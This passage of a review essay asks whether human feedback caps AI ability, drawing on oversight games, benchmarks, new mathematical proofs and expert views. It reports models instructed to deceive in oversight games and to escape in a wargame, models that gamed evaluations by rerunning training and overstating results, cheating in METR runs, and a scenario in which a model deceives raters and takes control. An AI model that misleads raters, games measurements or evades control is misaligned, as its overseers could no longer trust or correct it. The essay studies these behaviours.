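where each $R$ is a rating for skill at that particular game. Two equal players each win half the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena. They had many pairs of models play four games, fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game, and used the lines to predict success at a general gap of 400 points.

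| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed at random would score 50%. At wider gaps, the predicted rates generally fall further, and the rate for debate levels off at about 50%.

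These predictions already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Small steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time.

The falling rates are weaker evidence for the rater ceiling than they seem. In the code game, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. On some of the debate question sets, more capable models were better judges but no more persuasive as debaters. The experimenters had also told the models under oversight to deceive. Good work should be easier to recognise when the model isn't trying to deceive, though reinforcement learning against a fallible judge can lead to deception without any instruction.

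### Known skills or new ones

The main objection to this line of work is that in most of the experiments the student was pretrained on a great deal of human text about the task. The weak labels may only have indicated which of its existing skills to use. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage and warn that it could make their own results too optimistic.

*Trust Functions* shows how large the effect can be. On general-knowledge questions, the smallest Qwen teacher scored 52.6%. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% before any training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. By the PGR formula, a student that learned nothing would have recovered 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring gains from the untrained student. In their chess experiment, the student solved 38.1% of the puzzles after training on unfiltered moves from a teacher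 that solved fewer than one in ten. The teacher is unlikely to have taught it that much, so the student probably already had some of the skill.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pretraining directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 saved stages of one model's pretraining and 317 of another's, both with about 7 billion parameters, and trained each stage on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest stages did not outperform the supervisor, but later ones did, by a margin that grew and eventually levelled off. A stage's success correlated closely with how easily a simple classifier could detect the relevant concept in the model's internal activations before any training on the weak labels. The labels seem to have drawn out something the model had already learned in pretraining, much as Lambert's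 elicitation theory would predict.

How much this objection matters depends on the goal. An AI that only has to match people could get most of its skills from human text, and weak raters might be enough to bring those skills out. The objection is decisive only when these results are used to show that human feedback can lead a model to something no person knows.

The AlexNet experiment partly answers it. The vision model had learned from images without labels, so it could not have seen the answers in training. But it had probably learned to group similar images, in which case it needed AlexNet's labels only to name the groups.

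A cleaner experiment would start from a model whose pretraining contains no examples of the skill above a known level. The chess models in *Transcendence* already meet that condition. Researchers could take one trained on players rated up to 1000 and train two copies of it with reinforcement learning for the same number of games. The first copy would learn from 1000-rated players' preferences between moves, given before the result of the game is known, and the second would learn from wins and losses. If the rater ceiling holds, the first copy should stall near the best play that those players can recognise, while the second should keep improving. A third copy, trained on the preferences of 1500-rated players, would show whether stronger raters raise the limit. The researchers would also need to sample the original model many times to see how often it already finds the strong moves, to rule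 out the possibility that training only made those moves more frequent.

Experiments with language models need a different way to keep the answers out of pretraining. Invented rules, such as the string puzzles Yuan and colleagues used, would achieve this but have little to do with ordinary work. Forecasts are more realistic. A model whose training text ends on a certain date could learn from people's preferences between predictions about later events. Researchers could then check its predictions against what happened to see whether it had become more accurate than its judges or only more persuasive.

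## What frontier systems show

Nobody has run experiments that clean on a frontier model. Developers usually change size, data, rewards and thinking time all at once between releases, and outsiders have to work out which change mattered. A few releases come close to isolating one change. Some recent models have also solved problems whose answers no rater could have known.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

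GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest test of pretraining by itself. It was the company's largest chat model at the time, and its post-training resembled that of the earlier GPT-4o, with human demonstrations and RLHF. OpenAI's o-series models, starting with o1 in 2024, instead learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

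At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini scored 87.3%. But GPT-4.5 did best on SWE-Lancer, a collection of real freelance programming jobs, completing 32.6%, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4o and 10.8% for o3-mini.

More pretraining therefore raised scores on both tests, and reinforcement learning greatly raised the score on one. The AIME result counts against the parameter account, which predicts small gains from a change of reward, but not decisively. o3-mini also spent far longer reasoning about each problem, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its score came from that. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, solved four times as many competition problems as its predecessor, GPT-4o, so if human feedback imposes a ceiling on such models, GPT-4o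 had not reached it.

The research group METR compares generations of models by the length of the tasks they can do. It records how long skilled people take on each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives this length as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 coincides with the introduction of reasoning training, and the later models combine better pretraining with much more reinforcement learning.

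The gain from GPT-4 to o1 was far smaller in choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use computing time in machine-learning research, with the best human expert attempts set at 1. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and o1 scored 0.07, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.14. Early reasoning training seems to have helped much more with carrying out a well-defined task than with deciding what to try next.

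### How developers divide their compute

The SemiAnalysis estimate in Lambert's slides implies that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 13 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training in early 2024, and will use nearly 8 times as much for post-training as for pretraining by the end of 2026. If their combined compute grows about tenfold over that period, they will still use roughly as much for pretraining at the end as at the beginning, despite its smaller share.

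Scale AI, which supplies training data to several developers, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). That figure describes one supplier's orders, not how laboratories use their chips. DeepSeek's published figure for R1-Zero puts reinforcement learning at under 4% of pretraining compute, which shows how small this stage still was at the start of 2025.

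Training also competes for compute with inference, which is running models to answer requests. Patel estimates that inference takes 30–50% of a laboratory's compute. Some inference is now done for research. OpenAI said in an announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

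Even if RLHF takes only a small part of the 55% that SemiAnalysis assigns to post-training, it may still be useful. Human comparisons are scarce, so a developer can't spend much compute on them.

### Why differences between models are hard to explain

Developers rarely publish enough to settle such questions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, for instance, describes the training data only in general terms, as diverse datasets that include public information from the internet. An outsider cannot tell how much text the model learned from or which rewards OpenAI used.

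Even the scores depend on how the tester runs the model. In each row of this table the model's parameters stay the same.

| Model | What the testers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning effort, from low to high | 76.7% → 89.8% on a programming benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeping its reasoning between steps and summarising old context | 7.8% → 38.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark |
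| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counting apparent cheating as success instead of failure | 11.3 hours → over 270 hours on METR's tasks |

The Opus 5 scores are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, which also reports that performance fell slightly at the two highest effort settings, where the model wrote more complicated programs with more mistakes. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8% in the official set-up, but which model is ahead depends on the set-up.

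METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, excluding attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust.

Differences between successive models can be much smaller than this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Sol scored 88.8 and the previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0. Such a gap does not show whether parameters, data or rewards produced it. Large jumps are more informative, but only about the combined effect of all the changes.

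### Mathematical results that no rater knew

New theorems avoid one of these problems, because a model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, asked Claude Fable 5 about the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn each point into another point using only additions and multiplications. It says that if such a map's Jacobian determinant (a measure of how much the map locally stretches space) is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions:

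$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends the three points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone can check this by hand. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman checked the example. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the two-dimensional version of the conjecture remains open.

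Some mathematicians were unimpressed. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, Andrew Blumberg said the example showed little more than that there are a great many polynomials, which machines can search more easily than people can.

That objection doesn't fit the 722 papers OpenAI released on 6 October, which addressed 372 open problems, or families of problems, and all came from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only 21% were counterexamples, and that most of the rest proved or disproved a general statement. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The solutions covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics on a list ranked by AI systems. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real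 part above 7/8, where earlier work had excluded only a sliver that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

The model worked with little help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that in most cases it received a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model made progress on 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not said which problems the model failed to solve. A list of those failures would have been at least as useful for finding a ceiling as the list of successes.

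By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

In November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part exactly 1/2. He had worked on it for months with an internal version of Claude. He chose a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his own knowledge of some of the mathematics. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified it within a day, using several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their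 statement of full confidence in it. The Fields medallist James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the argument.

### Which ceilings these results refute

These systems went beyond anything their raters knew, so an RLHF stage doesn't confine a whole model to existing human knowledge. This refutes the broadest version of the ceiling claim, in which any dependence on human feedback is fatal. It leaves the rater ceiling largely intact, because a limit set by what raters can recognise still allows discoveries like the Jacobian counterexample, which people had failed to find since 1939 but could recognise in minutes.

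The Riemann proof goes further, because no person could have read its 17 million lines and rated them as correct. The model produced good work that software could verify but unaided raters couldn't have recognised. Mathematicians may also need years to work through the October papers, each of which took the model a few hours. Human comparisons of finished proofs could hardly have supplied the training signal at that pace. However, neither company has published which rewards it used, and a system trained only with RLHF after pretraining might still be unable to do any of this.

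The results are less informative about the base-model ceiling. Testing it would require sampling the base model thousands of times on the same problems and using a proof checker to find any successes, and no one has published such a test. Pachocki's observation that solutions started to arrive when OpenAI switched to a better pretrained model fits this account well, as do the contents of some papers. For example, the main step in the zeta-function paper combines two existing methods of comparison, which a model trained on both literatures might occasionally do before any reinforcement learning.

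Sutton's position is also still tenable, though in a narrower form. A model can apparently solve a famous problem in three hours without lasting changes to its parameters. If AGI requires learning from experience, it must be for other kinds of work, where the necessary information isn't in the training data or the prompt.

The mathematical successes are still good evidence against a simple account in which the supply of human text limits what models can discover. None of these proofs was in that text. Where a machine can check the answer, a model can produce knowledge that people lacked even after the text runs out.

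### Progress where a check exists and where it does not

If rewards are the bottleneck, models should improve fastest on tasks that can be checked automatically. Progress in mathematics fits this prediction. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, and that Fable 5 reached 88% within months.

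Programming has improved quickly too, but less evenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users. Developers can test serving code automatically, so the availability of automatic tests can't fully explain these differences.

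Writing quality is judged by human opinion. Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.7 more tasteful than earlier models, and a spokesperson told Axios (*AI's taste test*, 2026) that this meant output closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great work. Progress in writing has been harder to see. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* that Opus 5 led a broad index of benchmarks on release, yet an unusually large number of people strongly disliked talking to it. They complained of repeated verbal tics and endless, overcomplicated sentences. He speculates that Anthropic had concentrated on training the model for bounded tasks under another model's direction.

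The tics in Opus 5's prose are evidence against the rater ceiling, because readers notice them at once. If the model were held back by what people can recognise, readers wouldn't be able to fault its prose. The tics look more like the result of a poor reward model or of the developer's priorities.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures a similar shortfall. The model is given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Researchers agree with the benchmark's labels about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The model had not yet learned the human taste that may eventually limit it.

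Tests of ordinary office work combine all these kinds of task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its index of general capability.

One reason may be that skills transfer less than developers hope. Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of reinforcement learning environments, told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation from trained tasks to new ones, but also "fundamental limitations". Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told Patel that progress is uneven even within mathematics. In 2024, AI could solve olympiad geometry problems in seconds by brute force but had trouble with the more playful puzzles of combinatorics. If a model solves a famous problem by connecting two fields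 it has learned thoroughly, Sanderson doubts that the solution reveals much about the model's value as, say, an editor.

### Tasks that are cheap to repeat

It is easy to check whether an AI using a computer has completed a task, such as ordering an item or filing a tax return. Yet Patel writes in his June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that progress in computer use has been slow compared with mathematics and programming. He gives no benchmark figures, and names some ordinary causes, such as a shortage of good visual data and the amount of context that video takes up. But he thinks people have overlooked another cause, the lack of what he calls grindability, which means that a developer can run the task many times from the same starting point.

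Code satisfies this condition almost perfectly. A developer can put a software project with a missing feature into a container, make a thousand copies, and have an agent try to add the feature in each. Comparing the attempts then shows which choices worked. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of popular websites and applications, but this takes a lot of labour.

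Building a company is much harder to learn through repeated attempts. If one attempt takes two years, a thousand attempts in succession take 2,000 years. A thousand attempts at once would need a thousand sets of customers and investors, and each company would alter the market for the others. Each attempt may also yield only one result, profit or bankruptcy, by which to judge thousands of decisions. The same goes for winning court cases or elections. Patel concludes that an AI can master such work only if it learns a great deal from each experience, which current models don't.

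This changes the argument between Silver and Sutton and their critics, because a learner that needs thousands of attempts can't use profit as a reward, even though profit is grounded and free of raters' prejudices. Replacing human judgements with real consequences would therefore remove the rater ceiling in principle without improving the model in practice. Human feedback might even be more useful here, since an experienced founder can comment on a plan in an hour.

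Patel acknowledges a solution for computer use. Once models program well enough to build accurate replicas of applications by themselves, practice becomes easy to provide, and building the replicas is also good training. There is no obvious way to replicate an election, so developers are relying on transfer there, hoping that practice on millions of repeatable tasks will teach a model to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills anywhere.

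Patel regards this as an open empirical question but suspects that transfer is weak. His evidence is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model may do worse when used at a longer context length than it was trained at. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because it is about input length. A model could have trouble with long inputs and still transfer skills well between subjects.

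### Long contexts or learning on the job

A new employee may take six months to become useful. People who think scaling is enough believe a model could also learn on the job, without a new learning algorithm, if its six months of experience were kept in its context, the text it can consult while it works.

At Patel's earlier figure of 2,000 words an hour, a thousand working hours come to 2 million words, or somewhat under 3 million tokens. That amount is plausible, since several commercial models already accept about a million tokens. On this view, inefficient training doesn't matter as long as the model learns quickly within a session.

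The ARC-AGI-3 scores give this some support. With the same parameters, Sol scored nearly five times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one action to the next. A model that loses its conclusions after every step will look like a poor learner, whatever its abilities. However, OpenAI changed the settings for remembering and summarising together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

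Patel thinks that context can't replace lasting changes to the parameters. The model has to store intermediate results for every token in its context, so the memory it needs keeps growing as it learns. But people compress what they learn, and he argues that this is part of how they come to understand it, which is why six months of verbatim notes are different from six months of experience. He also complains that millions of users show a model where it goes wrong and how their organisations work, but almost none of this improves the model for anyone else.

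The waste is real, but it doesn't show that models fail to reach human level, since an employee's lessons mostly stay with one person too. If an AI system adapted to one company as well as a good employee does, it would match people at that part of the job, even if it forgot everything when the contract ended. Sharing lessons among millions of copies would be an advantage over people.

Everything then depends on whether models improve within a long context, and the evidence so far suggests they don't. In Epoch AI's board-game test, models that could see their previous attempts still made little progress. A person chose the direction of Alpöge's months of work with Claude, so that project isn't a clear counterexample.

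### Two tests of research ability

AI research combines most of these difficulties, since experiments give objective results but cost a lot to repeat. Two tests published in October 2026 appear to conflict on how good models are at AI research.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for its much slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

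Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun almost identical training several times, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Rerunning inflates scores because training is partly random. The best score from ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. An objective measurement can therefore be gamed much as a reward model can.

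Newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, did better but still didn't match it. Fable 5 also fell short when the testers gave it the original paper, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only obstacle.

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal has eight machine-learning tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. A run with the model cost $282 on average, against $9,123 with an expert.

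The standard of comparison is a more likely cause of the difference between the two tests than the separate coding agent, which had little effect. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do everything itself, its efficiency was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only directed the work. Epoch AI measured the models against a published innovation, selected from many attempts by many research groups, while TasteVal measured them against the best of about three experts with less than two days of computing time. A good researcher given Epoch AI's task might also have failed. Epoch AI also used a single task and somewhat older models.

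TasteVal rewarded competent use of known methods. Another model classified 540 of the submissions by originality and identified none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so the test can't show whether people are more inventive. It shows only that 40 hours of work on these tasks didn't require invention.

It also supplied a fast and reliable score, which open-ended research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and let the models work out how to measure their own progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts did not attempt this version, so human efficiency might have fallen as much.

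The test's fastest trend is in how efficiently models reach the experts' results. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up.

Both tests showed some weaknesses in judgement. In the TasteVal runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that worked on two unpublished research questions and had trouble abandoning unpromising approaches. The researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both resulting papers. Like raters, they judged the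 papers by reading them, but they already knew the results from their own research.

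## Expert positions, surveys and forecasts

Experts who look at the same AI systems disagree about what limits those systems, but few single out RLHF. Most critics think language models as a whole lack something, while most supporters defend pretraining combined with several kinds of reinforcement learning.

### Sutton and LeCun on what language models lack

Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models have no goal. He doesn't count predicting text as one because it doesn't change the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them ..." Without a goal, he argued, no answer is right or wrong, so a model has nothing to check its knowledge against. Patel suggested that pretraining gives a model a good prior, or starting point, for learning from experience. Sutton replied that a prior is a first guess about the truth, and that in this kind of training there is no truth to guess about.

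This objection applies better to pretraining than to RLHF or RLVR, which both reward some answers over others. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute what follows from a set of assumptions, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting and seeing what happens. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't contradict him.

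Patel also asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, and Sutton's answer to this looks weaker. He saw no reason in principle why that must fail, but said it had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a different history in Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* In 2017, Clark says, most people expected general-purpose AI to come from agents trained from scratch on harder and harder tasks. Those agents became superhuman at the tasks they practised but did not become general. Pretraining on human data has so far worked much better, and developers now build agents on top of pretrained models.

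The two men also disagree about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that seal hunting in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called copying a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, language models have learned the part that evolved last and still lack the trial-and-error learning it builds on.

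Sutton has since estimated that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital. He and Javed founded Oak Lab to supply what is missing by building agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their algorithm, continual backprop. He therefore sees this ceiling as a fixable fault in current training.

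Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is what models learn to predict. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta in 2025, as Transformer reports. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the summary. If a video shows a glass falling off a table, a model that predicts pixels has to predict where every splinter lands, while one that predicts summaries only has to predict that the glass will break.

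LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that acts and learns from the results. An agent with a good model of how its actions change its surroundings, called a world model, could test a plan in simulation before acting. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen, but such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it. If he is right, replacing human raters with an automatic check would not solve the main problem.

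### Deutsch on choosing one's own aims

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computation, objects to training by reward of any kind. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he uses "thinking" to mean creating new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing and criticising their guesses. In his view, no test known in advance can identify the true explanation, and people revise their aims as they go.

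His example is chess. Programmers have improved chess engines since the 1940s by narrowing their search to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a different game. A chess engine can't have such ideas because its designers improved its play by excluding them.

Deutsch concludes that a stream of externally imposed rewards "would be poison to such a program", and that developers will have to stop training programs to meet testable objectives. He argues that even a test for independence would defeat itself, like a compulsory school subject in disobedience that gave extra credit to pupils who didn't turn up. His argument counts equally against human raters, proof checkers, and Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards. It also doesn't support the scale accounts, because he thinks human brains and AGIs could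 think the same thoughts, given enough speed and memory.

The argument does not rule out that selection by a test could produce a thinker, even if no test can define good thinking. Deutsch's own history of the human mind suggests that selection for faithful copying produced minds that could later do science. He argues that brains evolved because preserving cultural knowledge helped people survive, and that the ability to innovate brought almost no benefit for hundreds of thousands of years. Training a network to satisfy raters might similarly produce a thinker as a side effect.

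He offers historical evidence that rewards can suppress creativity. In his account, prehistoric societies rewarded conformity and punished deviation so thoroughly that for most of human history hardly anyone invented anything. But those people could already think, and it is less clear how rewards affect a network that is still learning to think.

Recent mathematical results don't test Deutsch's claim, because people chose the problems. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark of research proposals comes closer to testing it, but it rewards agreement with experienced researchers, which Deutsch would hardly accept as a sign of independent thought. His claim is relevant to AGI as this reference defines it only if some human cognitive tasks require people to set their own aims, as original research probably does.

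### Brockman, Amodei and Cotra

In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, addressed the debate about how far text models can go. "I think we have definitively answered that question," he says in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, "it is going to go to AGI." OpenAI had just stopped offering video generation, which relied on a different kind of model, closer to LeCun's approach, and kept that research only for robotics. Brockman conceded that OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models instead.

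Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. His main evidence that text models would reach AGI was that one had solved in 12 hours a problem that a physicist had been working on for some time. A single success can't support such a broad conclusion, but the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI published that October are much stronger evidence of the same kind.

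Brockman uses "text models" to mean the whole GPT series, including its post-training and its speech and image features, so he isn't claiming that pretraining or RLHF alone would be enough. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes his view that a model with better pretraining makes fewer mistakes when it later tries out ideas, so it learns from them faster. He also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI needed feedback from people using its models for real work. Some of that feedback would count as grounded under Silver and Sutton's test.

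Anthropic's Dario Amodei has kept the same general view of scaling since 2017. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he still thinks seven things matter, including compute, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and "an objective function that scales", presumably a training target that stays useful as compute grows. The rater ceiling concerns this objective. If people can't judge harder work, their preferences stop being a target that scales, and progress would then depend on finding another.

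Amodei's main doubt is about tasks whose results nobody can verify. When Patel suggested that this was an admission that models don't generalise, Amodei replied that they plainly do, and that even if they didn't, AI would still master every verifiable task. He counts software engineering as verifiable, but not deciding whether a whole company is on the right course. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, and adds that developers can check the parts of many tasks that can't be checked as a whole. Amodei is puzzled that models lack the ability Sutton says is missing, but thinks the gap probably doesn't matter, because learning within a long context falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

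Ajeya Cotra, who also wrote the biological anchors report, published a scenario in 2022 that comes closest to denying the ceiling claim. In it, a company trains one large model with human feedback on many different tasks, and Cotra assumes that scaling this up would be enough to produce transformative AI. She doesn't argue for that assumption at length, because her purpose is to show what could go wrong. In the scenario, the raters make mistakes, so the model learns that deceiving them sometimes earns a higher rating than honest work, and it eventually takes control.

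Cotra treats the raters' poor judgement as a danger to people, whereas Silver and Sutton treat it as a limit on AI. Both could be right. Reliably misleading raters takes some understanding that they lack, but that understanding needn't improve a model's answers. The raters' poor judgement might then limit how useful a model is to people without limiting what it can do.

### Sutskever, Hassabis and the September 2026 discussion

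Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. In a remark quoted by Transformer, he says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He expects large computers to remain necessary but no longer sufficient. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind takes a similar view. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, reports him saying that his organisation splits its effort equally between scaling and innovation, and that he expects AGI to need both.

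The same post quotes John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, as saying "it's hard to know what we need." In 2024 he told Patel that longer tasks would require more capable models, and that a stronger model might do the right thing in an area where a weaker one needed a lot of special training. He gives scale an important role but doesn't present it as the whole answer.

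In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked Schulman and two others what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligent AI hasn't transformed the world by 2036. The question assumes that progress has stalled, so naming the most plausible obstacle is not the same as predicting that it will stop AI.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks it possible but unlikely that AI will become extremely good at anything developers can turn into a benchmark or a training environment yet never generalise to the real world. He considers it unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. That outcome would also require continual learning to remain unsolved.

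Schulman agreed and added that models are held back by their weakest abilities. A model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive if it has poor judgement or can't check its own work. He said that a new model impresses everyone and then starts to feel dumb after a month of use, and that this cycle might repeat more times than people expect.

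Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, wondered how far the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, even AI systems that slightly outperform every human researcher might improve the recipe for a while and then reach its limits. None of the three named human feedback as the most likely obstacle, although Schulman's point about checking is related, because if a model can't detect its own errors, someone or something else has to.

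### What surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). The question concerned scaling and did not mention RLHF, so respondents could have chosen "unlikely" because of any of the three ceilings, or because they expected text or electricity to run out.

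The survey question was also broader than some coverage suggests. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question asked about "current AI approaches", which include much else. The phrase may or may not cover the large-scale RLVR that followed, since a respondent who doubted the methods of early 2025 might count RLVR as more of the same or as the new idea that was needed.

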